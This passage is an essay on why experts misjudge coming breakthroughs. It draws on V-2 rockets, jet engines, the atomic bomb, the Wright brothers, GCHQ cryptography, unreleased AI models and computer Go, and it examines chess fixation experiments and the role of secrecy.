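In a 1947 lecture, published as *The Rocket as a Weapon of War in the British Forces*, Crow recalled that in the 1930s his department had considered designs with ranges of 500 and 900 miles, roughly the distances from London to Berlin and Rome. As war approached, it had to drop them and concentrate on small anti-aircraft rockets. It had chosen solid fuel "to avoid complexity of design", which made sense for a two-inch-wide rocket that factories had to produce in very large numbers. The choice became a problem only when Crow used the same technique to judge a weapon with a different purpose.

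His conclusion did not hold for every solid-fuel rocket, either. His team's first experimental motor, tested in 1937, had a layer of plastic between the charge and the tube. The charge burned outwards from a star-shaped hole in the middle, so hot gas did not touch the thin steel wall. But the plastic turned fluid in warm conditions and tacky in the cold, so the team switched to a loose charge in a thicker, heavier tube. Some twenty years later, American engineers bonded large charges to their casings and let them burn from a hole in the middle. One result was the two-stage Polaris missile, which was first launched from a submarine in 1960 and could fly more than 1,000 miles. Cherwell and Crow were right about cordite rockets as Britain built them in 1943, but their condition was probably narrower than they realised.

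### A committee on gas turbines

An American committee made a similar mistake about aircraft engines. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to drive a turbine, which drives the compressor. In a jet engine, the remaining energy leaves as a fast exhaust that pushes the aircraft forward. In 1938 an officer sent the US Navy an enthusiastic report on Swiss gas turbines, and the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences whether such turbines could propel ships. The Academy's committee included Theodore von Kármán, one of the leading aerodynamicists of the time.

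In the passage on aeroplanes that later writers usually quote, the committee's 1940 report said that existing aircraft engines weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower and that a gas turbine was likely to weigh at least 13 to 15. Getting a gas turbine close to 1.1 pounds seemed "beyond the realm of possibility with existing materials". The German Heinkel He 178 had already flown on a jet engine on 27 August 1939.

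The committee's estimate was too high by a factor of about twenty, judging by the Junkers Jumo 004, which powered German jet fighters from 1944. The engine weighed about 1,600 pounds and gave about 2,000 pounds of thrust at rest. Horsepower equals thrust in pounds times speed in miles per hour, divided by 375. If the engine kept 1,600 pounds of thrust at 500 miles per hour, it delivered about 2,100 horsepower, or one horsepower for about every 0.75 pounds of weight.

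The gas turbines the committee knew were heavy because nobody had needed light ones. *1940 turbines* (2013), a blog's transcription of an article from the time, describes oil refineries as their only use so far. A refinery turbine stands on a concrete floor and has to run for years, so its builders had little reason to save weight. A fighter engine can have a much shorter life. The Jumo 004 lasted 25 hours at best, partly because a nickel shortage in Germany forced its designers to make the hottest parts from aluminium-coated mild steel. It met the weight limit with worse materials than the committee could have assumed.

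This case is weaker evidence of expert blindness than its fame suggests. The Navy had asked the committee about ships, and the committee gave good advice by recommending a naval gas-turbine programme. Its remark about aeroplanes was a side issue, and the jet-engine work in Germany and Britain was secret. Still, even without knowing about the He 178, the members could have asked how much of a refinery turbine's weight was unnecessary in an aircraft.

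Engine makers had similar doubts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, Herbert Wagner, who was in charge of airframes at the German firm Junkers, thought the engine division too cautious and hid his jet project from it. His engine was ready for testing in mid-1938 but could not keep running under its own power. In the United States, the jet work went to companies that built turbines for power stations, such as General Electric and Westinghouse, and not to the main aircraft-engine makers. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* (2012) explains that the Army Air Corps gave the engine makers no contracts because it thought them too busy with war production, so their absence does not show that they failed to see the value of the new method.

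### Why the old method slows down

A technique's performance often follows an S-curve when plotted against the effort people have spent on it. Progress is slow while they are learning to make it work at all, fast when they can improve every part of it, and slow again when only small or expensive improvements remain.

By about 1940, making aeroplanes with piston engines and propellers go faster took large increases in power. Air resistance grows roughly as the square of an aeroplane's speed, so the power needed grows as the cube. To go from 400 to 500 miles per hour, a fighter needs almost twice the power (1.25³), and the larger engine adds weight and air resistance of its own. At about the same speeds, the propeller tips approach the speed of sound and start to waste power.

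A jet engine has the opposite problem. The share of the exhaust's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is

2/(1 + w/V)

where V is the speed of the aircraft and w the speed of the exhaust relative to it. With an exhaust at 1,200 miles per hour, this share is 34 per cent when the aircraft flies at 250 miles per hour and 59 per cent when it flies at 500. A good propeller at moderate speed manages about 80 per cent. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, compared the two for the speeds that designers then had in mind and concluded that jets had little promise. He was right for those speeds. Jets were a poor way to fly slowly, and in 1923 all aeroplanes flew slowly by later standards.

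A successor therefore often performs worse at first than the method it will replace, because its parts are crude and people test it on tasks that suit the old method. Suppose the incumbent scores 90 and has a limit of 100, while the successor scores 20 and has a limit of 300. If both follow S-curves (logistic curves with a growth rate of 0.4 a year), the successor will have gone from 14 to 20 in the past year. A forecaster who projects that gain of about six points a year will expect it to catch up in twelve or thirteen years, but it will do so in less than five.

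But the forecaster doesn't know that the successor's ceiling is 300. A successor with the same growth rate and a ceiling of 60 would also have gone from 15 to 20 in that year, but it would never catch up. The incumbent's ceiling is just as uncertain, since a pause in progress can look like the top of the curve until someone finds a new improvement. S-curves describe many past replacements well, but mostly because the person drawing them already knows where each curve ended.

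In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant described a sign that can help people anticipate a breakthrough, which he called a presumptive anomaly. In Thomas Kuhn's account of science, an anomaly is an observation that the accepted theory cannot explain. A presumptive anomaly occurs when the existing technology still works well, but scientific theory implies that it will fail under some future conditions or that a very different system would do much better. By the late 1920s, for example, aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly near the speed of sound, where propellers would work badly. It also implied that designers could make much better compressors and turbines by treating the blades as wings.

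Frank Whittle, then a Royal Air Force cadet, considered high-altitude flight at 500 miles per hour in a 1928 student thesis. He ran his first jet engine in 1937. Hans von Ohain, who designed the He 178's engine, had trained as a physicist. Both reasoned from what future aircraft would need, whereas the piston-engine makers had customers who wanted better piston engines. Constant's idea fits this history well, and a forecaster could use it by asking under what conditions theory predicts that the usual method will fail. Asking this does not guarantee a correct forecast, though. Von Kármán knew the relevant aerodynamics as well as anyone, and he still served on the committee that judged gas turbines too heavy for aircraft.

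### Experiments on fixation

Psychologists have studied in the laboratory how a familiar method can hide a better one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. For example, if jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, you can measure 100 by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice. After five puzzles that worked this way, people had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The familiar method still works, but it is quicker to fill A and pour off enough to fill C. More than 80 per cent missed the short method. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the short method could solve, such as measuring 25 with jars of 28, 76 and 3. Of the people who had practised the long method, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of a control group who had not. Many of those who failed said the puzzle had no solution.

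People who have just solved five puzzles are not experts. Earlier claims that real experts are rigid rested on thin evidence. One experiment found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled repeat found that experience with liquids helped. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested chess players on chess problems.

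In the first experiment, players had unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position. One win took five moves and used a well-known pattern, the smothered mate, while a less familiar win took only three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw almost the same position with one bishop moved, so that only the shorter win was possible. The researchers also gave this second position to weaker players, to measure how hard the shorter win was to find when the familiar one was unavailable.

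| Players (number) | Found the shorter win when both were possible | Found it when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | not tested |
| International masters (6) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A club players (8) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B club players (8) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C, average players (8) | not tested | 0% |

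The familiar win, a smothered mate, reduced the chess experts to roughly the level of players three standard deviations weaker, who would normally have no chance against them. All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who failed to find one searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically eight or nine seconds. Another group of strong players, who had seen both solutions, predicted that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter win, but none did.

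The effect shrank as skill increased, contrary to the popular idea that knowledge itself makes people rigid. The grandmasters saw the familiar win first, like everyone else, and then found the better one. Only six grandmasters took part, but in a second experiment with more ordinary positions, the stronger players again did better. International masters and grandmasters found the best move in 92 per cent of cases, masters in 69 per cent and candidate masters in 35 per cent.

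In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) used records of chess players' eye movements to identify a likely cause. The players' first idea drew their attention to the parts of the board that fitted it, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. This plausibly describes a scientist who studies photographs of a rocket and looks for a ramp.

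But the comparison with the V-2 is imperfect. In the chess problem the familiar method worked, so the players had no sign that they should look further. In 1943 the familiar method failed, because cordite could not explain the objects at Peenemünde. Every chess expert found the other win when the familiar one was unavailable, whereas Cherwell kept to his conclusion even after Lubbock had explained the alternative to him. He behaved more like the people in Luchins's experiment who called the puzzle insoluble. He had also spent months arguing his position in front of Churchill, which gave him a stake that the chess players did not have and that Luchins's puzzles cannot measure.

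### Have the experts already used up their ideas?

Another conjecture, which circulates in online discussions of forecasting, is that surveys of experts select for pessimists. Specialists enter a field with fresh ideas and test them over the years. The breakthrough comes when one of these ideas works. So before then, a survey of established experts mostly reaches people whose own ideas have failed and who are pessimistic as a result.

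Suppose 100 specialists have one idea each, every idea has a 1 per cent chance of working, and 80 of the ideas have failed. The chance that at least one of the other 20 works is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Surveying the 80 specialists whose ideas failed would not reveal this chance if each judged the field by their own experience.

The conjecture has to be conditional because experts also hear about their colleagues' plans, and 80 failures are real evidence that the problem is hard. Surveying only the 20 experts with untested ideas might well produce worse forecasts. People tend to believe in their own ideas, so each might report a 30 per cent chance when the true figure is 1 per cent, and most such forecasts would be false alarms.

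The history only partly supports the conjecture. Crow fits it fairly well, because he had tried a better solid-fuel design and had to abandon it. Cherwell does not, since he had no rocket designs of his own to fail, and neither does the Academy's committee, whose members had not tried to build an aircraft version of the engine they were judging. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901, after a disappointing season with a glider, he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. He was then the discouraged expert the conjecture describes, but the failure also led him to distrust the published figures for lift and measure them himself in a wind tunnel, and he flew in 1903. A proper test would ask many specialists for forecasts, record which of them still had untested ideas, and compare how accurate the two groups were.

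## How much of the surprise does secrecy explain?

In 1940 the American gas-turbine committee did not know that a jet aeroplane had flown, and it might have judged better if it had known. Lord Cherwell did not know until October 1943 that Shell had built a liquid-fuel motor, but he kept to his conclusion after he found out, so secrecy does not always explain an expert's mistake.

### Peak knowledge

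In a 2017 essay on artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that most specialists are badly placed to see a breakthrough coming. A goal is reached when somebody has all the pieces of the solution, so the date depends on peak knowledge, which is what the best-informed project knows. A typical specialist has only average knowledge and mistakes how hard the goal looks to him for how far away it is.

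Suppose a goal requires ten insights, and each of 1,000 specialists has a 50 per cent chance of having each one, with all the chances independent. A typical specialist has five of the ten and thinks the field is halfway there. The chance that a given specialist has all ten is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is 1 − (1 − 1/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62 per cent.

Nobody in this example hides anything. Secrecy is only one reason a specialist can fall behind the leaders. He can also fall behind because he hasn't read what they published, or has read it and doesn't believe it.

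Yudkowsky added that even the leaders can be wrong until shortly before they succeed. He cited Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi, who later built the Chicago reactor. Szilard recalled that in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said ten per cent.

Fermi is a weaker example than he seems. He gave his ten per cent estimate soon after the news of fission, before anyone had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases spare neutrons. Even for a good forecaster, one in ten of the events given a ten per cent chance should happen. *Failures in technology forecasting* (Aird, 2020), a reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that such cases are a biased sample. It also discusses nuclear weapons as a technology developed largely in secret, which makes them a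 poor guide to forecasting in open fields.

The leaders' uncertainty limits how much secrecy can explain. If they can see success coming only a year ahead, full publicity would give everyone else at most a year's warning. The Wrights began to design a powered machine after their gliding season of 1902, about a year before they flew. Fermi's first test piles, in the autumn of 1941, implied that each reaction would set off only about 0.87 others, even in a pile of unlimited size. The figure first passed 1 in the summer of 1942, a few months before the reactor ran. Secrecy can't explain why an expert called either goal remote four years beforehand, because nobody had the answer then.

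### What silence is worth

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician then working on applications of machine learning, granted in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of the published research. But she said that this is always possible, and that a person who takes it too seriously can be persuaded of anything. If outsiders see no evidence of a nearly finished project, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

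The better people keep secrets, the weaker the evidence an outsider gets from finding no signs of a project. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some team is close to success, then looks for signs and finds none. If such a team would leave no sign 20 per cent of the time, and there are never false signs, the chance that the team exists falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 per cent. If it would leave no sign 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.90), or about 9 per cent. Constantin's reply is therefore strong in a field where people talk freely, but almost worthless when a project is well guarded.

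She also said that new papers from the main machine-learning conferences impressed her about half the time, and the other half she was surprised that researchers could not already do what the paper described. She thought that if hidden research were far ahead, her surprises would not balance like this, unless the researchers were unusually cunning about what they released.

This test could detect some kinds of secrecy but not a simple delay. If every laboratory published all its work two years late, readers would see the same mix of impressive and disappointing papers, two years later.

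### The physicists stop publishing

Physicists did not keep fission itself secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's paper came out on 6 January 1939, and physicists around the world soon understood that it might lead to a bomb. In April Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the German army about explosives. In June Siegfried Flügge, who worked in Hahn's institute, explained the possible uses of nuclear energy in a scientific journal and then in a daily newspaper. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published their theory of fission on 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland (dates from Kant 2002, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*).

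Szilard asked his colleagues early in 1939 to hold back their results. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and that spring it published evidence that each fission releases several neutrons. A general halt came only in 1940, when the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send papers on uranium to a committee that could ask authors to wait. One important paper still came out that June, reporting Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of element 93, now called neptunium. After that the Americans published almost nothing of importance on the subject, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from the gap in the journals that the work had become secret.

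The halt therefore hid measurements, methods and the size of the effort, but not the idea. By December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had told the army in a secret report that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make an explosive thousands of times stronger than existing ones. In 1940 and 1941 his colleagues also realized that a reactor might produce a second explosive, now called plutonium.

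Keeping one measurement secret probably mattered. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs few enough, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the figure. In Germany Walther Bothe's measurement gave a misleading result, which according to Kant helped turn the Germans away from carbon. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a plant in Norway. Publishing Fermi's figure would have exposed the error. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army seems to have preferred heavy water partly because pure carbon would cost too much.

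The Germans also faced shortages that had nothing to do with secrecy. In 1940 Harteck tried to build a small reactor from uranium oxide and dry ice. He received all the oxide available at the time, but it was not enough to multiply neutrons. Kant thinks that with more material Harteck might well have had a working reactor before Fermi, though that seems optimistic.

### Farm Hall

From July 1945 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. On 6 August the officer in charge, Major T. H. Rittner, told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb, and Hahn announced it to the others at dinner. The transcripts are one of the best records of experts learning that someone else had reached their goal.

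"I didn't think it would be possible for another twenty years," Hahn said of the atomic bomb, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Heisenberg did not believe "a word of the whole thing". He asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium", and when the others said no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. In the excerpts in Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), he suggested that some American dilettante had fooled the authorities. Hahn said he would bet on that explanation. They abandoned it only after the official announcement at nine o'clock.

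Secrecy clearly contributed. Hahn remarked that if the Americans really had the bomb, they had been very clever in keeping it secret. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, complained that the physicist Samuel Goudsmit had "led us up the garden path". Goudsmit, who had headed the Allied mission that searched for the German project, had let Heisenberg keep thinking that Germany was ahead.

But the Germans knew that Americans were working on uranium. Hahn recalled that he could see their interest from what two American collaborators had sent him up to 1940. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's former student, remembered a letter from 1940 in which an acquaintance was separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, with General Electric. About a year before Hiroshima, a Foreign Office contact told Heisenberg that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and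 asked whether this was possible. Heisenberg answered no "with complete conviction". The threat may have been only a rumour, but it was an explicit warning that the Americans had such a bomb, and he rejected it on technical grounds.

Heisenberg judged by what his own project could do. Kant puts the number of scientists on it at not much more than seventy to a hundred, in scattered groups that often disliked one another. Karl Wirtz said that Germany had had one man working on a method of separating isotopes and the Americans might have had ten thousand. According to the official announcement, the American project had more than 100,000 workers. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 his group would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men. In *Europhysics News*, the Belgian physicist Amand Lucas (2007) argued that the Germans thought they alone could develop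 nuclear weapons, and that they had told their government so. Lucas was arguing against the physicists' later excuses, but this belief also explains their surprise. They assumed that no one else could do what they could not.

### The size of the bomb

Heisenberg was also unsure how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms and was now saying two tons. Heisenberg replied that they did not know whether it was 50, 500 or 5,000. Later that evening he admitted to Hahn that he had never worked it out, because he had never believed that anyone could get pure uranium-235.

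Heisenberg then tried to work out how much uranium a bomb would need. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 10²⁴ atoms, which is roughly 2⁸⁰, so if every fission causes two more, it takes 80 generations to split them all. He thought a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and sets off in a random direction after each one. After 80 such steps it is typically √80 × 6, or about 54 centimetres, from where it began, so he took that as the radius of the ball of uranium. He said the ball would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that it would weigh about 13 tons, which no bomber of the time could lift.

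The error is requiring the whole chain to stay inside the ball. If each fission releases two neutrons, the chain will still grow when nearly half of them escape. A bare uranium-235 ball needs a radius of 8 or 9 centimetres and a weight of about 50 kilograms for the chain to grow, so the figure Hahn remembered was right.

The forecast depends heavily on how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. Heisenberg guessed that the Americans had 100,000 mass spectrographs, machines that sort atoms by weight, each producing a milligram of uranium-235 a day, or about 30 kilograms a year in total. At that rate, 50 kilograms would take less than two years, one ton would take 33 years and 13 tons would take more than 400. A physicist who thought a bomb needed a ton or more could reasonably say that it was decades away, even if he was right about American industry.

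It is hard to say how much this error shaped the German programme. Lucas follows the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, who traced it back to 1940 and thought it led the Germans to put the bomb aside. In Britain that year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls used the right method with inaccurate data and estimated the critical mass at about one pound, which was far too low but persuaded the British to begin. Heisenberg's own remark that he had never done the calculation counts against Rose's account, as does a German army report of February 1942 that put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms.

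Von Weizsäcker soon offered another explanation, that the physicists had not built the bomb because they did not want to on principle. Hahn immediately said he did not believe this. Bernstein and Cassidy reject it too, and the dinner conversation supports them, since physicists who knew how to make a bomb and chose not to would have had no reason to call the announcement a bluff. In the excerpts in the American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts*, Heisenberg takes a position between the two, saying that he had been sure Germany could build a reactor but had never thought it would make a bomb, and was glad of that.

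The remarks made on 6 August are weak evidence of what the men had predicted earlier, because Hahn was recalling his expectation from memory. The British officers also transcribed only what they thought useful, and in translation. The closest thing to a dated forecast is from June 1942, when the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources at hand, according to German History in Documents and Images. The Americans tested theirs three years and one month later. The physicists' estimate of the task was quite good, but they wrongly assumed that no other country would commit the resources.

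By 14 August, eight days after the news of Hiroshima, Heisenberg had worked out a much better calculation and presented it to the others. He had learned a few things from the newspapers, most usefully that the bomb worked.

### The admiral who knew

Disbelief among people who knew the secret suggests that secrecy was not the main cause. Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief of staff, knew about the American atomic bomb project and still thought it would fail. Harry Truman recalled in his memoirs that Leahy was in the room when Vannevar Bush explained the weapon to him in the spring of 1945, before the first successful test on 16 July. Leahy called it the biggest fool thing the country had ever done and said, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

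Leahy had run the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, so he could fairly claim expertise in explosives, but only chemical ones. The best of those were perhaps one and a half times as powerful as TNT by weight, while a kilogram of uranium, completely split, releases as much energy as more than ten thousand tons of TNT. Leahy had access to the project's conclusions but lacked the physics to evaluate them, so he relied on the field he knew. He was not a domain expert on nuclear energy, and Truman wrote the story down about ten years later. Even so, it shows that a briefing may not be enough to convince someone.

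### What the Wrights published

Unlike the builders of the bomb, the Wrights published a good deal before they succeeded. They divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and control, and began with control. In 1899 they tested a kite whose wings they could twist so that one side lifted more than the other. They then built gliders to the same design. When the 1901 glider lifted much less than the published tables predicted, they built a six-foot wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes.

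Those tests showed the Wrights that the constant engineers used to calculate lift, which dated from the eighteenth century, should be about 0.0033 rather than 0.005. The old value overestimated lift by about 50 per cent. Their 1902 glider had better wings and a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings, and the brothers could turn it safely. They then made their own petrol engine and designed propellers by treating each blade as a wing that moves in a circle.

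On 18 September 1901, Wilbur Wright told the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago about his first two seasons of gliding. He said that builders could already make good enough wings and engines, and that once they solved balance and steering "the age of flying machines will have arrived". Newcomb's article in *McClure's* appeared the same month, so he could not have read the lecture before writing it. By October 1903 he could have read it, because the society had printed it and the Smithsonian had reprinted it in Washington, where Newcomb lived.

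Newer results were public too. On 2 April 1903 Octave Chanute, by then the brothers' friend and adviser, described their gliders to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris. In June Wilbur spoke in Chicago again and reported hundreds of glides from the 1902 season, the longest 622 feet. The society printed this lecture too. Newcomb's essay appeared in *The Independent* on 22 October. Two weeks earlier *The New York Times* had suggested that a flying machine might take mathematicians and mechanics one to ten million years.

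A careful reader of the gliding results could have worked out in the summer of 1903 that powered flight needed only ordinary engineering. A glider that sinks about one foot for every eight it travels needs thrust equal to an eighth of its weight to fly level, so a machine with the Flyer's weight and speed would need about 7.5 horsepower, plus the power lost in the propellers. The Wrights' engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, and a good mechanic could build one like it.

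The brothers did hold back their wind-tunnel tables, and their patent application of March 1903 was confidential. But the results that made success likely were in print. Newcomb had probably not read about them, since the society was a body of Midwestern engineers and the Wrights made bicycles.

### The Wrights stop flying

Secrecy became important after the first flight. The Wright brothers gave the press a short statement on 5 January 1904, and in May they invited reporters to a field near Dayton, Ohio, but the machine failed to take off properly and few reporters came back. The first published eyewitness account of a full circle in the air appeared in a beekeeping magazine, whose owner, Amos Root, had driven over to watch in September 1904.

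After their 24-mile flight in October 1905, the Wright brothers stopped flying for two and a half years. They feared that competitors would copy the machine before they could sell it, and they refused to show it to any government that had not first agreed to buy it. They announced their distances in letters, but many readers in Europe did not believe them. French experimenters had copied the Wrights' gliders from Chanute's descriptions, which left out how the rudder and the twisting wings worked together, and the copies flew badly. Some of these experimenters concluded that the Wrights were exaggerating.

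In January 1906 the editors of *Scientific American* argued much as Constantin did. They doubted that American reporters, who they said would climb down a chimney to get a story, could have missed flights of many miles near a sizeable town. But such flights were likely to go unreported, because the field was out of the way, the neighbours had got used to the flights and newspaper editors did not think them worth a journey. The magazine's staff then wrote to the witnesses the Wrights had named, and changed their minds that spring when the witnesses confirmed the flights.

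Wilbur Wright flew in public near Le Mans on 8 August 1908, and the French doubters apologised. Secrecy explains much of the disbelief between 1905 and that day. It cannot explain Newcomb's 1903 essay, or his doubts in October 1908, after crowds had watched both brothers fly.

### How long did successes stay hidden?

The table gives the concealment gap, the time between a private success and its public disclosure, for several cases. The Wrights have two gaps because they announced their success long before they let the public see it.

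| Success | Achieved | Public disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrights' first powered flight | 17 December 1903 | Statement to the press, 5 January 1904 | 19 days |
| Wrights' 24-mile flight | 5 October 1905 | First public display, 8 August 1908 | 2 years 10 months |
| He 178 jet aeroplane | 27 August 1939 | After the war | About 6 years |
| V-2 rocket | 3 October 1942 | Churchill's statement, 10 November 1944 | 2 years 1 month |
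| Chicago reactor | 2 December 1942 | Official American report, 12 August 1945 | 2 years 8 months |
| Atomic bomb | 16 July 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 3 weeks |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | November 1973 | December 1997 | 24 years |
| AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui | October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | Under 4 months |

The gap can understate the effect of secrecy, because people also hide work in progress. The atomic bomb was secret for only three weeks after it worked, but the Americans had already hidden the project for years. The table also can't include successes that people are still hiding.

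Public-key cryptography has the longest gap in the table. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, which nearly everyone had thought impossible. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it could be done in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The agency kept both results secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method the next year. The public therefore got the method about four years after Cocks found it, rather than 24.

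Secrecy probably did cause a mistake in those few years. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had a related idea in 1974. His professor showed little interest, and a reviewer for a computing journal rejected his paper as outside the mainstream of cryptography. A reviewer who knew that GCHQ already had a working method would hardly have dismissed the subject. This reviewer is a better example of an expert misled by secrecy than Newcomb or Heisenberg, because he had nothing public to overlook and no warning to reject.

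### Unreleased AI models

AI companies in late 2026 are somewhat like the Wrights after 1905 in that they often announce results but withhold the machine. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). The company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, relied on the same model.

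Outsiders are better placed to check these results than the French were in 1906. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, so mathematicians can check them without trusting OpenAI or seeing the model. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. But the manuscripts don't include the facts that matter most for predicting what the model will do next, such as how many problems it tried and failed to solve, how much people helped it and what the work cost.

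The lag between private and public models is hard to measure because outsiders depend on the dates companies choose to give. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. In between, it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, so anyone who judged the state of the art by ChatGPT was out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lag would hide a more than threefold increase in task length (2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4).

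The GPT-4 figure does not apply to every model. OpenAI publicly discussed the risks of GPT-6 Astra about four weeks before it began releasing the model on 3 September 2026, so specialists at least knew that it existed. The lag for its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, has no end date. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans for an October release.

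Constantin's argument from silence has therefore lost some of its force since 2017, when the leading laboratories published much more of their work. A specialist who sees no sign of an ability in the public models learns what those models could do when they were released, but has to guess what the companies have developed since. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside the companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. These evaluators would see much of what the staff see, though confidentiality rules could still keep them from telling other specialists.

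## Why did computer Go specialists expect another ten years?

In the spring of 2014 a reporter asked Rémi Coulom when a computer would beat a professional at the board game Go without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. *Wired* printed the interview in May, and the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reproduces the exchange. A computer won such a game seventeen months later. Coulom was as well qualified to judge as anyone, having written Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest Go programs, and pioneered the method that all the leading programs used.

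### Why exhaustive search fails

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers and so on, then scores the positions these sequences lead to. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who created the Go program Fuego, explained in *Go-bot, go* (2014) why this method fails in Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves at each turn and a Go player about 250. Looking d moves ahead therefore means examining 40ᵈ positions in chess and 250ᵈ in Go. A computer that can examine 10¹⁵ positions can search nine moves ahead in chess but only six in Go.

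Programs can skip branches that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best this reduces the work to about its square root, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 6 in chess and 16 in Go. If computers double in speed every two years, a chess program gains a move of lookahead about every five years and a Go program every eight.

Judging the positions where the search stops is even harder. In chess, counting the pieces usually shows who is ahead. In Go, all stones are alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive. That may not become clear for another hundred moves.

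### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a position is by playing random games from it to the end and counting the wins, rather than by judging the position itself. The program repeatedly follows the tree of moves it has built so far to a position at the edge, plays both sides at random until the game ends, adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path, and adds a new position to the tree.

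The program also needs a rule for choosing which branch to follow. In the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the best-known one, which picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of random games that began with this move, w the number of those that were wins, N the number of games played from the current position and c a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose the program has played 100 games, with c = 1:

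| Move | Wins / games | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten games are weak evidence. If C then loses four times in a row, its total falls to 0.86 and the program turns to B. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins. As Schaeffer and his co-authors explained, a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is a safer choice than one with 7 wins in 10.

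Random games mislead the program when only one reply works. If a group of stones survives only when its owner answers at one point out of 200, a random player will almost always let it die. In March 2014 Crazy Stone lost the final of a computer tournament in Tokyo because it misjudged such a fight. Programmers reduced the problem by making the games less random, for example by storing small patterns of stones with good replies.

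### Had progress slowed?

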